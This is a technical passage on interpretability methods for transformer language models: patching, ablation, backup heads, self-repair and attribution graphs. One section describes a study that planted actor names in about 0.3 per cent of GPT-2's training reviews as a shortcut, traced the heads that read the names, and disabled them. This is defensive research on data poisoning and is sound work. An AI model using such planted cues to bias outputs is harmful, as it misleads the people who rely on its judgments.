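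The researchers replaced the output of each head and MLP at the prompt's last position with its output for an athlete in a different sport, and let the change affect the logits only through the direct path. Few components had much effect. The most important heads mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, which suggests that the sport was already represented at that token.

Head L16H20 has two roles. At the end of the prompt, it reads the sport from the name's position and writes it towards the output. At the name's position, it typically attends to that same position and writes the result back there, where several other important heads then read it.

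The researchers built a classifier from this head by multiplying its OV matrix by the output vectors for the three sports. When they applied it at the end of the name in place of everything from layer 16 onwards, it identified the sport for 98 per cent of the athletes. Unlike an ordinary probe, this classifier uses the model's own weights and wasn't trained on the sports, so it shows what the head would copy.

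The same classifier was about 90 per cent accurate at layer 6, ten layers before L16H20. It still worked fairly well when the model had seen only the athlete's name, without a question or example before it. Averaging out all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards at this stage had only a slight effect, so attention in those layers contributed little. The first two layers bring the parts of the name together, and the MLPs after them look up the sport.

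This case fits copying better than selection, because the athlete's sport is already fully represented at the name and later heads read it out. It is less clear that this content is a decision, because the model looks up the sport even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The representation at the name also holds other attributes of the athlete, so the rest of the prompt has to make the sport the relevant one. The researchers suspect that the golf example raises the logits of all sports, in which case the stored fact would determine which sport's logit is highest.

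### Locating rules and choosing facts

*A Implies B* (2024) examines a task in which the model must reason from rules and facts in the prompt. A typical problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the truth value of C. Worked examples earlier in the prompt show the model how to write a short proof. The first token of the proof should be "A", the fact that makes C true. If the question is about E, the first token should be "D".

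The experimenters changed only the letter in the question and patched the query, key and value of each head separately. This shows whether a head's contribution changes because of where it reads or because of what it finds there. In Gemma-2-9B, they identified four groups of heads, which one head from each can illustrate:

- L19H11 acts at the letter in the question and places over 85 per cent of its attention on the conclusion of the matching rule. Patching its query has a large effect.
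- L23H6 acts at the final colon and gives about half of its attention to the letter in the question. Only patching its value has a large effect, so it reads from the same place on both prompts and copies different content.
- L26H12 also acts at the colon and gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the sentence with the relevant fact. Here the query matters.
- L30H9 gives about 80 per cent of its attention to the letter that should begin the proof, and again the query matters.

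The study calls them rule-locating, rule-moving, fact-processing and decision heads. The attention shares leave out the worked examples.

To test whether such heads are enough, the experimenters let 13 of them run normally and froze all the other heads at their activations for the altered question. In the table, a score of 1 is the model's normal preference for the correct letter, and a negative score is a preference for the other letter.

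| Heads that behave normally | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All except rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 |

*A Implies B* concludes that every group of heads is critical. This is clearly right for the rule-locating and decision heads, because without them the score does not recover at all. But it is too strong for the fact-processing heads, because without them the score still rises from −1.0 to 0.17, about 60 per cent of the way to the full circuit's score.

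In the last step, L30H9 selects the answer by attending to the right letter among those already in the prompt. An earlier step is copying. After L19H11 finds the matching rule, L23H6 carries that result to the end of the prompt, with much the same attention pattern whichever rule it is. A single circuit can therefore copy an intermediate decision and use it to select the final answer.

The study also describes the models as lazy because they seem to do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question, although they could have worked out both C and E in advance. Changing the letter in the question can't test this, because a token can't affect earlier positions, so the model's computation before that letter is identical in both prompts. Swapping the truth values in the facts is a better test. The fact-processing heads showed the strongest effects there, which supports late processing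 but doesn't rule out earlier work. Small three-layer models trained only on this task behaved differently, and a probe could decode part of the answer from their second layer.

Mistral-7B, an open model from Mistral AI, has the same four groups of heads. Like Gemma-2-9B, it uses its rule-locating and decision heads again when a later part of the proof calls for a rule. Neither model is very reliable even on the "or" problems. Mistral-7B gives a correct proof in about 70 per cent of cases and Gemma-2-9B in about 83 per cent. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, several fact-processing heads affect the output without going through the decision heads.

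### Actor names that sway a film review

In the logic problems the right facts determine the answer, but a model can also learn to rely on a cue that should be irrelevant. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive training reviews and another's into a few negative ones, changing about 0.3 per cent of the training set. The model's accuracy on new reviews shows that it learned to use the names.

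| Review | With the "positive" actor | With the original name | With the "negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

For path patching, the researchers took positive reviews containing the "negative" actor and swapped that name for a neutral one of the same length. Three heads in the last two layers, led by L11H2, had most of the direct effect on the label. L11H2 attended more to the shortcut name than to a neutral name. It also copied different content from the shortcut name, and wrote more strongly towards the negative label. The researchers traced the heads' values back mainly to MLPs, especially the first one, which probably adds information about the actor at the name's own position.

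They then took reviews with a neutral name and patched in activations from the "negative" actor, but only along the route from the first MLP through these heads to the output. In positive reviews, this lowered accuracy from 83.1 to 72.1 per cent, while using the actor's actual name lowered it to 63.5. The route reproduced about 57 per cent of the drop. In negative reviews, where the name helps the model, it reproduced 69 per cent of the gain. Disabling the late heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6, with little change on reviews that kept their original names.

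Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision, made before the model has processed the whole review. The name's position contains nothing from the text after it, but the heads read it at the very end, in layers that also have access to evidence from other words. The model still classified 54 per cent of positive reviews correctly when they contained the "negative" actor, so the name hadn't settled the label.

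Late fetching fits this case best, with the name supplying evidence that the model weighs against everything else. How much the name counts depends on training. When the researchers put shortcut names into 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. In that model the name settles the answer, which is much closer to copying a finished decision. However, the circuit analysis covers the model with the weaker shortcut.

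### When a patch creates its own route

All of these experiments replace the whole output of a component, or a head's whole query, key or value. A head can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers also patch single directions. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v .$$

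This patch replaces the activation's component along $v$ with the one from the second prompt and leaves the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer exactly as expected through a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation.

Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

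Next, we patch from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two hidden values that don't normally carry the input to the output. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction $v$ appears to carry the input, but the third value, which actually carries it, is still 1. The patch used variation in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second one.

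Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They studied the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the circuit. They used distributed alignment search, a training procedure, to find the direction whose patching best reversed the position signal. They split that direction into a part that the MLP's output matrix passes on and a part that it maps to zero. The table uses the "lost" formula, averaged over prompts.

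| What they patched | Logit difference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that it maps to zero | 0% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole activation slightly helped the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Removing the part of this direction that can't reach the output by itself eliminated most of the effect. By contrast, further tests suggested that the direction in the residual stream faithfully represents the position signal.

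Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real representations will normally have some part that later weights ignore, since nothing in training forces the representations and weights to line up. A test that penalises such a part could therefore reject good directions. Their example is the third hidden value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They calculate that removing the part of that direction that the output weights ignore changes the result of the same patch from 5 to 1.8.

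That example is weaker than it looks because it depends on leaving the remaining direction at less than unit length. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse. The disputed direction $v$ passes the rescaled test too. The output weights read only one direction in this network, so patching that direction always sets the output, and the test doesn't distinguish good directions from bad ones. The MLP in GPT-2 small is a fairer case, since its output matrix can read up to 768 dimensions.

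Wu and colleagues' objection to the size of the effect is harder to dismiss. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, whereas the same method had flipped about 85 per cent in earlier work on another model, so they consider the search a failure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this complaint. They argue that several components usually share a task, and that three components that each remove half of the preference would together reliably flip the answer.

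The two sides disagree more about the purpose of a patch than about the mathematics. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of the toy network would swap the labels "dormant" and "faithful". In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They also consider it unlikely that the MLP really contains two directions that carry the position and normally cancel out, because their results suggest that almost any MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

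A direction that changes the answer is useful for controlling a model, wherever it comes from. But a claim about routing is about what carried the information in the normal run, and the result for the whole MLP is strong evidence against the trained direction having carried it. Replacing a head's entire output avoids this problem because the head actually produces the new output on some prompt, though later layers may still receive a combination of that output and the original prompt's activations that no single prompt would produce.

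## Removing heads and blocking attention

Ablation removes a head's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. This is the most direct test of whether the model needs the head, but another value has to replace the missing output, and later layers may respond to the change. The answer's logit can therefore fall by much more or much less than the head normally contributes.

### What replaces a head's output

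Suppose a head adds 5 to the "yes" logit on a prompt whose answer is "yes", and 3 on a matching prompt whose answer is "no". Over equal numbers of both prompts it adds 4 on average. Three kinds of ablation give three different results on the "yes" prompt:

| Replacement for the head's output | Amount added to "yes" | Apparent effect of the head |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal run) | 5 | – |
| The average over both prompts | 4 | 1 |
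| The output from the "no" prompt | 3 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | 5 |

Zero ablation removes everything the head writes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. During training, later layers adapted to that constant part, so losing it can disrupt them even if the head carries no information about the answer.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output and removes only what varies between prompts, so the result depends on which prompts go into the average. If they are all sentences that end in a name, the averaged output may still indicate that a name comes next. The average can also be a vector that the head never produces on any real prompt.

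Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, usually a random one. That output is realistic, but it can bring in information that the original prompt doesn't contain. In the table, resampling removes the head's evidence for "yes" and adds the evidence it would have given for "no", so the effect is twice that of mean ablation.

Experimenters can also leave the head in place and block a single attention edge, so that position $i$ can't read from position $j$ in that layer. They set the attention score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity, which makes the weight $A_{ij}$ zero. The softmax then scales up the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1:

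$$A'_{ik} = \frac{A_{ik}}{1 - A_{ij}} \qquad (k \neq j).$$

This rescaling can have a large effect. In the earlier yes/no example, a head attended 0.9 to a "yes" at token A and 0.1 to a "no" at token B, for a logit difference of 3.2. Deleting only what the head copied from A would leave −0.4. Blocking the edge to A also raises the weight on B from 0.1 to 1, so the logit difference falls to −4. Half of that drop comes from the added weight on B. Blocking can also fail to remove all the information from A, because some may already have reached position $i$ in an earlier layer or may arrive through a third token.

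*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, uses a variant that disables only the selection of positions. It gives the chosen heads equal attention weights on all positions up to the current one, while their OV circuits still copy content.

### Blocking the subject in factual recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that blocked attention edges to examine how models recall facts. It used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute. The study tested a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly.

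At each layer, they blocked the last position from attending to either the subject or the other words. They did this in every head at once, over a window of 9 layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, and measured the probability of the correct attribute. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject.

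Part of the drop is a side effect of blocking the prompt's first token, which hurts these models' performance whatever that token is. This is probably because many heads give the first token a large share of their attention, which then has to go elsewhere. When the researchers left the first token visible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40 per cent, and there were still two peaks at different layers.

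The researchers then examined what information the residual stream holds at the subject's last token. They applied the model's output matrix to it and took the 50 highest-ranked words. In the upper layers, close to half of these words were associated with the subject on Wikipedia. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".

Geva and colleagues did the same with the output of each attention layer at the last position to see what attention delivers. In 68.2 per cent of GPT-2 prompts, the top word in at least one layer was the word that the model finally predicted. Blocking attention to the subject cut this to 30.2 per cent, and blocking attention to the other words cut it to 31.5 per cent. When attention put the right attribute first, that attribute had ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject itself. They conclude that attention uses the relation to determine which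 of the many attributes at the subject to extract.

A head's query can change how strongly the head attends to the subject, but its OV circuit applies the same transformation whatever the query. One head therefore can't extract "owner" on one prompt and "founder" on another just by changing its query. The relation could still select the attribute if different heads extracted different attributes and the relation determined which heads attend to the subject. The study has some evidence for such specialised heads. In 30.2 per cent of GPT-2's successful extractions, the OV weights of some head, applied to one of the subject's tokens, ranked the right attribute in the top ten. But most extractions had no such head, and blocking all heads in a layer together can't show which ones the model used.

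The low rank at the subject is also weaker evidence than it seems, because applying the output matrix reveals an attribute only if the stream already stores it in the form used for output. In the study of athletes described earlier, a classifier made from a head's OV weights could read the sport from the stream ten layers before the head. "Apple" could likewise rank 1,000th at the subject even if a head could easily read it there.

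The process that fills in the subject's attributes also differs between models. In GPT-2, zeroing the early MLPs at the subject's last token removed about 88 per cent of the words associated with the subject, while zeroing attention removed less than 30 per cent. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applied a similar knockout to newer models and found that early attention contributed more than the MLPs at that token in models based on Qwen.

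### When backup heads take over

In the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 small still favours the correct name without the three name mover heads that normally supply it. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed these heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference between the names fell by only 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately and adding the effects.

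In an extreme case, a model has two paths. On a "yes" prompt, the main head adds 4 to the logit difference, and the backup adds 4 only if the main head writes nothing. Removing the main head therefore leaves the logit difference unchanged.

| Removed | Main head adds | Backup adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Main head | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Backup | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

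When a main head has a backup, removing one head at a time suggests that neither matters, even though the answer depends entirely on the pair. Direct attribution finds the main head but gives the backup a score of zero, the same as a head with no role. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be completely hidden in this way from any score computed for one component at a time in the intact model.

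The effect of removing a head can also depend on the prompt. Suppose the backup relies on a word that is missing from a corrupted version of the prompt. Removing the main head then lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0 on the corrupted prompt but doesn't change it on the clean one. The main head does the same thing on both prompts, so a finding that removing it has no effect applies only to prompts where the backup works.

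If we remove the main head and freeze the backup at its normal output, which is 0 in this example, the answer disappears, which exposes the backup's compensation. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight backups in GPT-2 after removing the name movers, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

That test requires knowing which heads are the backups. To find them, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each candidate head, first from the intact model and then from the model without its name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking puts a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best ranking based on the intact model alone does so 67 per cent of the time.

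The ranking depends on which heads are missing rather than on damage in general. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much damage as losing the name movers, the figure fell to 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But the method is less convincing for other kinds of heads. In 11 of 12 further tests, its ranking agreed at least somewhat with a direct measure of how much each head compensates, but the average agreement was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match.

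### Why later components compensate

Researchers call this compensation "self-repair", although it can happen without any part of the model detecting that a head is missing. One possible cause is the final normalisation, which rescales the remaining outputs when one is removed. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backup heads still showed about 80 per cent of their increase.

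Another cause of self-repair is that some heads normally lower the answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines two heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, that lower the logit of a token the model is already predicting. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so these heads suppress it less and part of the lost logit returns. The two heads account for 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task. Backup heads instead respond to the name movers' output by changing how much they attend to the names.

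Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resample-ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time over a million tokens and compared each head's direct contribution to the logit with how much the logit fell. For many heads in the later layers, the logit fell by less than the head had contributed, but it usually still fell noticeably. A single-head ablation is therefore more likely to understate a head's role than to hide it completely.

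Rushing and Nanda attributed the effect partly to normalisation and partly to late MLP neurons that oppose particular heads, and they doubted that it has a single cause. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that it does. According to the paper, the compensating components always respond to the earlier component in proportion to its signal, rather than switching on when something is missing, and ablation only changes that signal.

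To test this, they place every replacement value on one scale. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the prompt, $a'$ its activation on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

The normal activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the opposite prompt's activation −1. For the head that adds 5 on "yes" prompts and 3 on "no" prompts, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 and swapping in the other prompt's output gives −1. Zero ablation gives −4, which is far outside the range of the head's outputs on the two prompts. The three kinds of ablation therefore also differ in strength, which the experimenter usually hasn't chosen.

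Ahmad and colleagues claim that the contribution $E$ of a later component follows a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $b$ doesn't depend on the dose. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more to the answer as the earlier signal weakens. An ordinary ablation experiment can't test this because it gives only two points, with and without the head. The rise of GPT-2's backups from 0.57 to 1.68 fits a straight line, but it would also fit a switch.

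The researchers therefore used intermediate doses. They asked four models whether simple statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the answer. They then varied the signal in those neurons and measured 81 later components, mostly neurons. The contributions of 68 changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of these had a negative $\gamma$. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two held-out doses fairly well, with $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On GPT-2's task with names, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the same pattern, all with a negative $\gamma$.

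This is good evidence that much compensation is gradual. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups respond more as more of the name movers disappear. But the straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond −1. Zero ablation often gives a dose outside that range, so the line may not predict its effect. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights point towards words such as "true" and "false", so the high proportion with a negative $\gamma$ may not be typical.

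### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, while patching in its activation from another prompt tests whether it is sufficient to change the answer. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used both to study how Pythia-1B makes a verb agree with its subject. The model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Let $G$ be the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one on the original prompt, and $G_{\text{other}}$ the same difference, for the same two verbs, on the prompt with the other form of the subject. The scores are

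$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{mean}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}},$$

where $G_{\text{mean}}$ follows mean ablation of the component and $G_{\text{swap}}$ follows swapping in its activation from the other prompt.

A head can score 0 per cent on necessity and 100 per cent on sufficiency. In the two-path model, suppose the main head adds −4 on a "no" prompt, so its average output is 0. Mean ablation on the "yes" prompt then sets its output to 0, which activates the backup and leaves the answer unchanged, so the main head's necessity is 0 per cent. Swapping in its output from the "no" prompt changes the logit difference from 4 to −4, because the main head's output is not 0 and the backup stays inactive. Its sufficiency is therefore 100 per cent. A head with a low necessity score may still carry the decision in the normal run.

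Yao and colleagues scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. They followed Pythia-1B through its 143,000 training steps and found that the route for agreement changed long after the model had learned the task. The model answered 99.0 per cent of test pairs correctly at step 2,000, compared with 94.8 per cent at the end.

| Training step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
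| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Agreement also came to depend on fewer neurons. The researchers needed about 555 MLP neurons at the subject to reach 50 per cent on both scores at step 2,000, and about 31 at the end of training. In each of ten smaller Pythia models, the set of three leading heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training, and the top head also changed in six of them.

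### How much of a neuron's effect passes through a head

These scores don't show whether a particular neuron at the subject sends its information through L15H7 or L13H7. To measure that, Yao and colleagues combine a swap with a freeze:

1. Swap in the neuron's activation from the prompt with the other form of the subject, and measure its sufficiency.
2. Repeat the swap, but hold what one head carries from the neuron's position to the last position at its original value.
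3. Subtract the second result from the first.

The difference is the part of the neuron's effect that needs that head:

$$R_{n \to h} = \text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n \text{ with } h \text{ held}).$$

Suppose swapping a neuron moves the model 10 per cent of the way to the other verb form. The same swap moves it only 4 per cent with L13H7 held fixed, and 9 per cent with L15H7 held fixed. Then 6 of the 10 percentage points depend on L13H7 and 1 depends on L15H7. The other 3 may go through different heads, although the effects may not add up exactly if the routes interact. For neurons that act after the head, the researchers instead swap the head's output, restore one later neuron to its original activation and measure how much of the head's effect disappears.

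Unlike removing the head, holding it at its original value keeps its usual output in place, so this step creates no missing signal for backup heads to respond to. But the method fixes the content the head reads, so if the neuron also changes how strongly the head attends to the subject, that part of the neuron's effect may remain.

Yao and colleagues applied the test to the 32 highest-ranked neurons at several points in training. Early on, most of the neurons that used either head worked through L15H7. Many then used both heads, and by the end most worked through L13H7. The study shows each neuron's split between the two heads as a colour rather than a number, and the colour leaves out all other routes. In the example, 6 of the 7 points that pass through either head go through L13H7, so the neuron would count as 86 per cent L13H7, even though that head carries only 60 per cent of the neuron's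 whole effect. The results are good evidence that the route shifted, but they don't show what share of the total effect passes through these heads.

For the final model, the researchers assembled a small circuit of ten neurons at the subject, L13H7, and eight neurons at the last position.

| Component | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| L13H7 alone | 67% | 68% |
| One trained direction in L13H7's output | 71% | 71% |
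| Whole circuit | 78% | 83% |
| Whole circuit, on 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Changing a single trained direction can alter an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, as the dispute over GPT-2's MLP showed. That is less of a concern here because changing the whole head has almost the same effect, and changing everything in the head except that direction barely affects the verb.

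L13H7 reads from the preposition, such as "to" in "the keys to the cabinet", as well as from the subject. Swapping what it reads at the subject has about twice the effect of swapping what it reads at the preposition. The two prompts differ only in the subject, so an earlier head must have copied the subject's grammatical number onto the preposition.

Five of the circuit's neurons also work against the right verb. Removing them all increased the model's preference for that verb by 24.7 per cent, which fits the view that opposing components are active in the normal run.

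L13H7 carries only whether the subject is singular or plural. That constrains the verb but doesn't choose between "is", "was" and "has", so the head carries something closer to a constraint than a finished decision. How later layers use the constraint also depends on the end of the prompt. When the researchers added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the circuit's sufficiency fell from 83 to 42 per cent, possibly because its last eight neurons work mainly when the verb directly follows a noun.

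## How attribution graphs treat attention

Patching and ablation test components that researchers already suspect are involved, so researchers often build an attribution graph first to find candidates. The graph shows how features in the model affected one another as the model produced one output token from one prompt. Such graphs provided some of the clearest evidence that a language model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. They include information that attention heads carried between positions, but they don't show which head carried it or why that head attended where it did.

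### Building a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has five steps:

1. Replace every MLP with a transcoder, a sparse substitute that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input.
2. Add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values on this prompt.
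4. Compute the linear effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the logits.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least.

The first step is needed because a single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder has far more units than the MLP, called features, and training keeps almost all of them at zero on any given token. The few active ones often have a meaning that one can describe. If $x$ is the MLP's input, then, leaving out constant biases,

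$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,a,$$

where $f$ sets weak activations to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, the direction it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector $d$, the direction it writes. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

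Such errors add up from layer to layer. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder in place of the MLPs, its top next token matched the original model's on only 50 per cent of test prompts. Step 2 corrects this for a single prompt by adding back the error term, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Every activation and logit then matches the original. The two models may still reach the same result in different ways, and the recorded error terms would be wrong on any other prompt.

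The attention softmax and the normalisation are the only nonlinear steps left between one feature and the next, and step 3 turns both into constants. The heads still copy content through their OV circuits, but with fixed attention weights.

The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is now a single number. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, give a compact formula for transcoders that write to only one layer. With slightly different notation, it is

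$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\; e_t^\top J_{s\to t}\, d_s .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the vector it writes and $e_t$ is the vector the target reads with. The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ carries $d_s$ to the target's layer and position. If the target is a logit, the output vector $u_y$ replaces $e_t$. A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it writes to, and its edge is the sum of these terms.

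The OV circuit enters through $J$. Suppose the source is at position $j$, the target is at a later position $i$, and one attention layer lies between them. Apart from the constant normalisation divisors,

$$J_{s\to t} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\; W^h_O W^h_V ,$$

where the sum runs over the heads in that layer. The resulting edge closely resembles a term in direct logit attribution, except that it starts from one feature instead of the whole residual stream and can end at another feature instead of a logit. If both features are at the same position, $J$ also includes the identity matrix, because the residual stream passes the vector on unchanged.

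The nodes of an attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the logits. Attention heads appear only within the edges between these nodes. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, apart from constant biases.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale those into each node so that they add up to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

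$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I .$$

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the logits, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

### Which head carried the information

In the yes/no example, the graph would have an edge of 3.6 from the "yes" feature to the "yes" logit and an edge of 0.4 from the "no" feature to the "no" logit. With a single head that copies perfectly, dividing the "yes" edge by the feature's strength gives the attention weight, 3.6 / 4 = 0.9.

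A real layer has many heads, and the edge gives only the sum of their contributions. An edge of 3.6 could come from one head or from 20 heads that contribute 0.18 each. If one head adds 5 to a feature and another subtracts 5, the edge is zero and the graph doesn't show that either head affected the feature.

Information can also travel through a chain of heads. At each layer between two features, it can stay in the residual stream or pass through any of the layer's $H$ heads. Suppose it has to get from one position to another across $L$ attention layers, and no third position is involved. Exactly one step must cross between the positions. That step can happen in any of the $L$ layers and through any of the $H$ heads, while each of the other layers offers $H + 1$ options, so the number of paths is

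$$L\,H\,(H+1)^{L-1}.$$

With 8 heads per layer, this grows as follows:

| Attention layers between the features | Possible paths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 144 |
| 3 | 1,944 |
| 4 | 23,328 |
| 10 | about 31 billion |

Many additional paths stop at tokens in between. Most paths carry almost nothing, but you can't tell which ones matter from the edge itself. The software adds up all the paths, layer by layer, without listing them. It does this in one backward pass from the target, the same procedure that computes gradients in training.

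Cross-layer transcoders make it even harder to tell where in the model information moved between positions, because an edge also adds up everything the source feature wrote at different layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in layer 1. This graph is much easier to read, but if the original model does rebuild "Copenhagen" over several layers, it no longer shows at which of those layers a head could have picked it up.

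### Why the head attended there

Suppose that, in the yes/no example, a feature at the last token produces the entire attention score gap of 2.2 by changing the head's query. Without this feature, the head would give each token an attention weight of 0.5, both logits would gain 2, and the logit difference would fall from 3.2 to 0, so the model would no longer prefer "yes". But if the feature writes nothing towards the logits itself, the attribution graph has no edge from it to the logits, because the attention weights are frozen and the feature's effect on the query can't change them.

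A follow-up experiment can miss the feature too. If we delete the feature but hold the attention weights at 0.9 and 0.1, the logit difference stays at 3.2, as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns fixed in this way in the perturbation experiments they used to check their graphs. Those experiments can confirm that content moved as the graph shows, but they can't reveal an influence on attention that the graph omits.

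Pruning then removes the feature, because a feature that acts only through queries or keys has no influence by the measure used to rank nodes. This may have happened to a word in one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has hardly any influence. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, but they can't confirm this from the graph.

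In other cases, the graph omits the part we most want to explain. When Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sally" after the second "Aunt", its graph has edges from "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit but doesn't explain why the model attended to that name. For the multiple-choice question about World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases where this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

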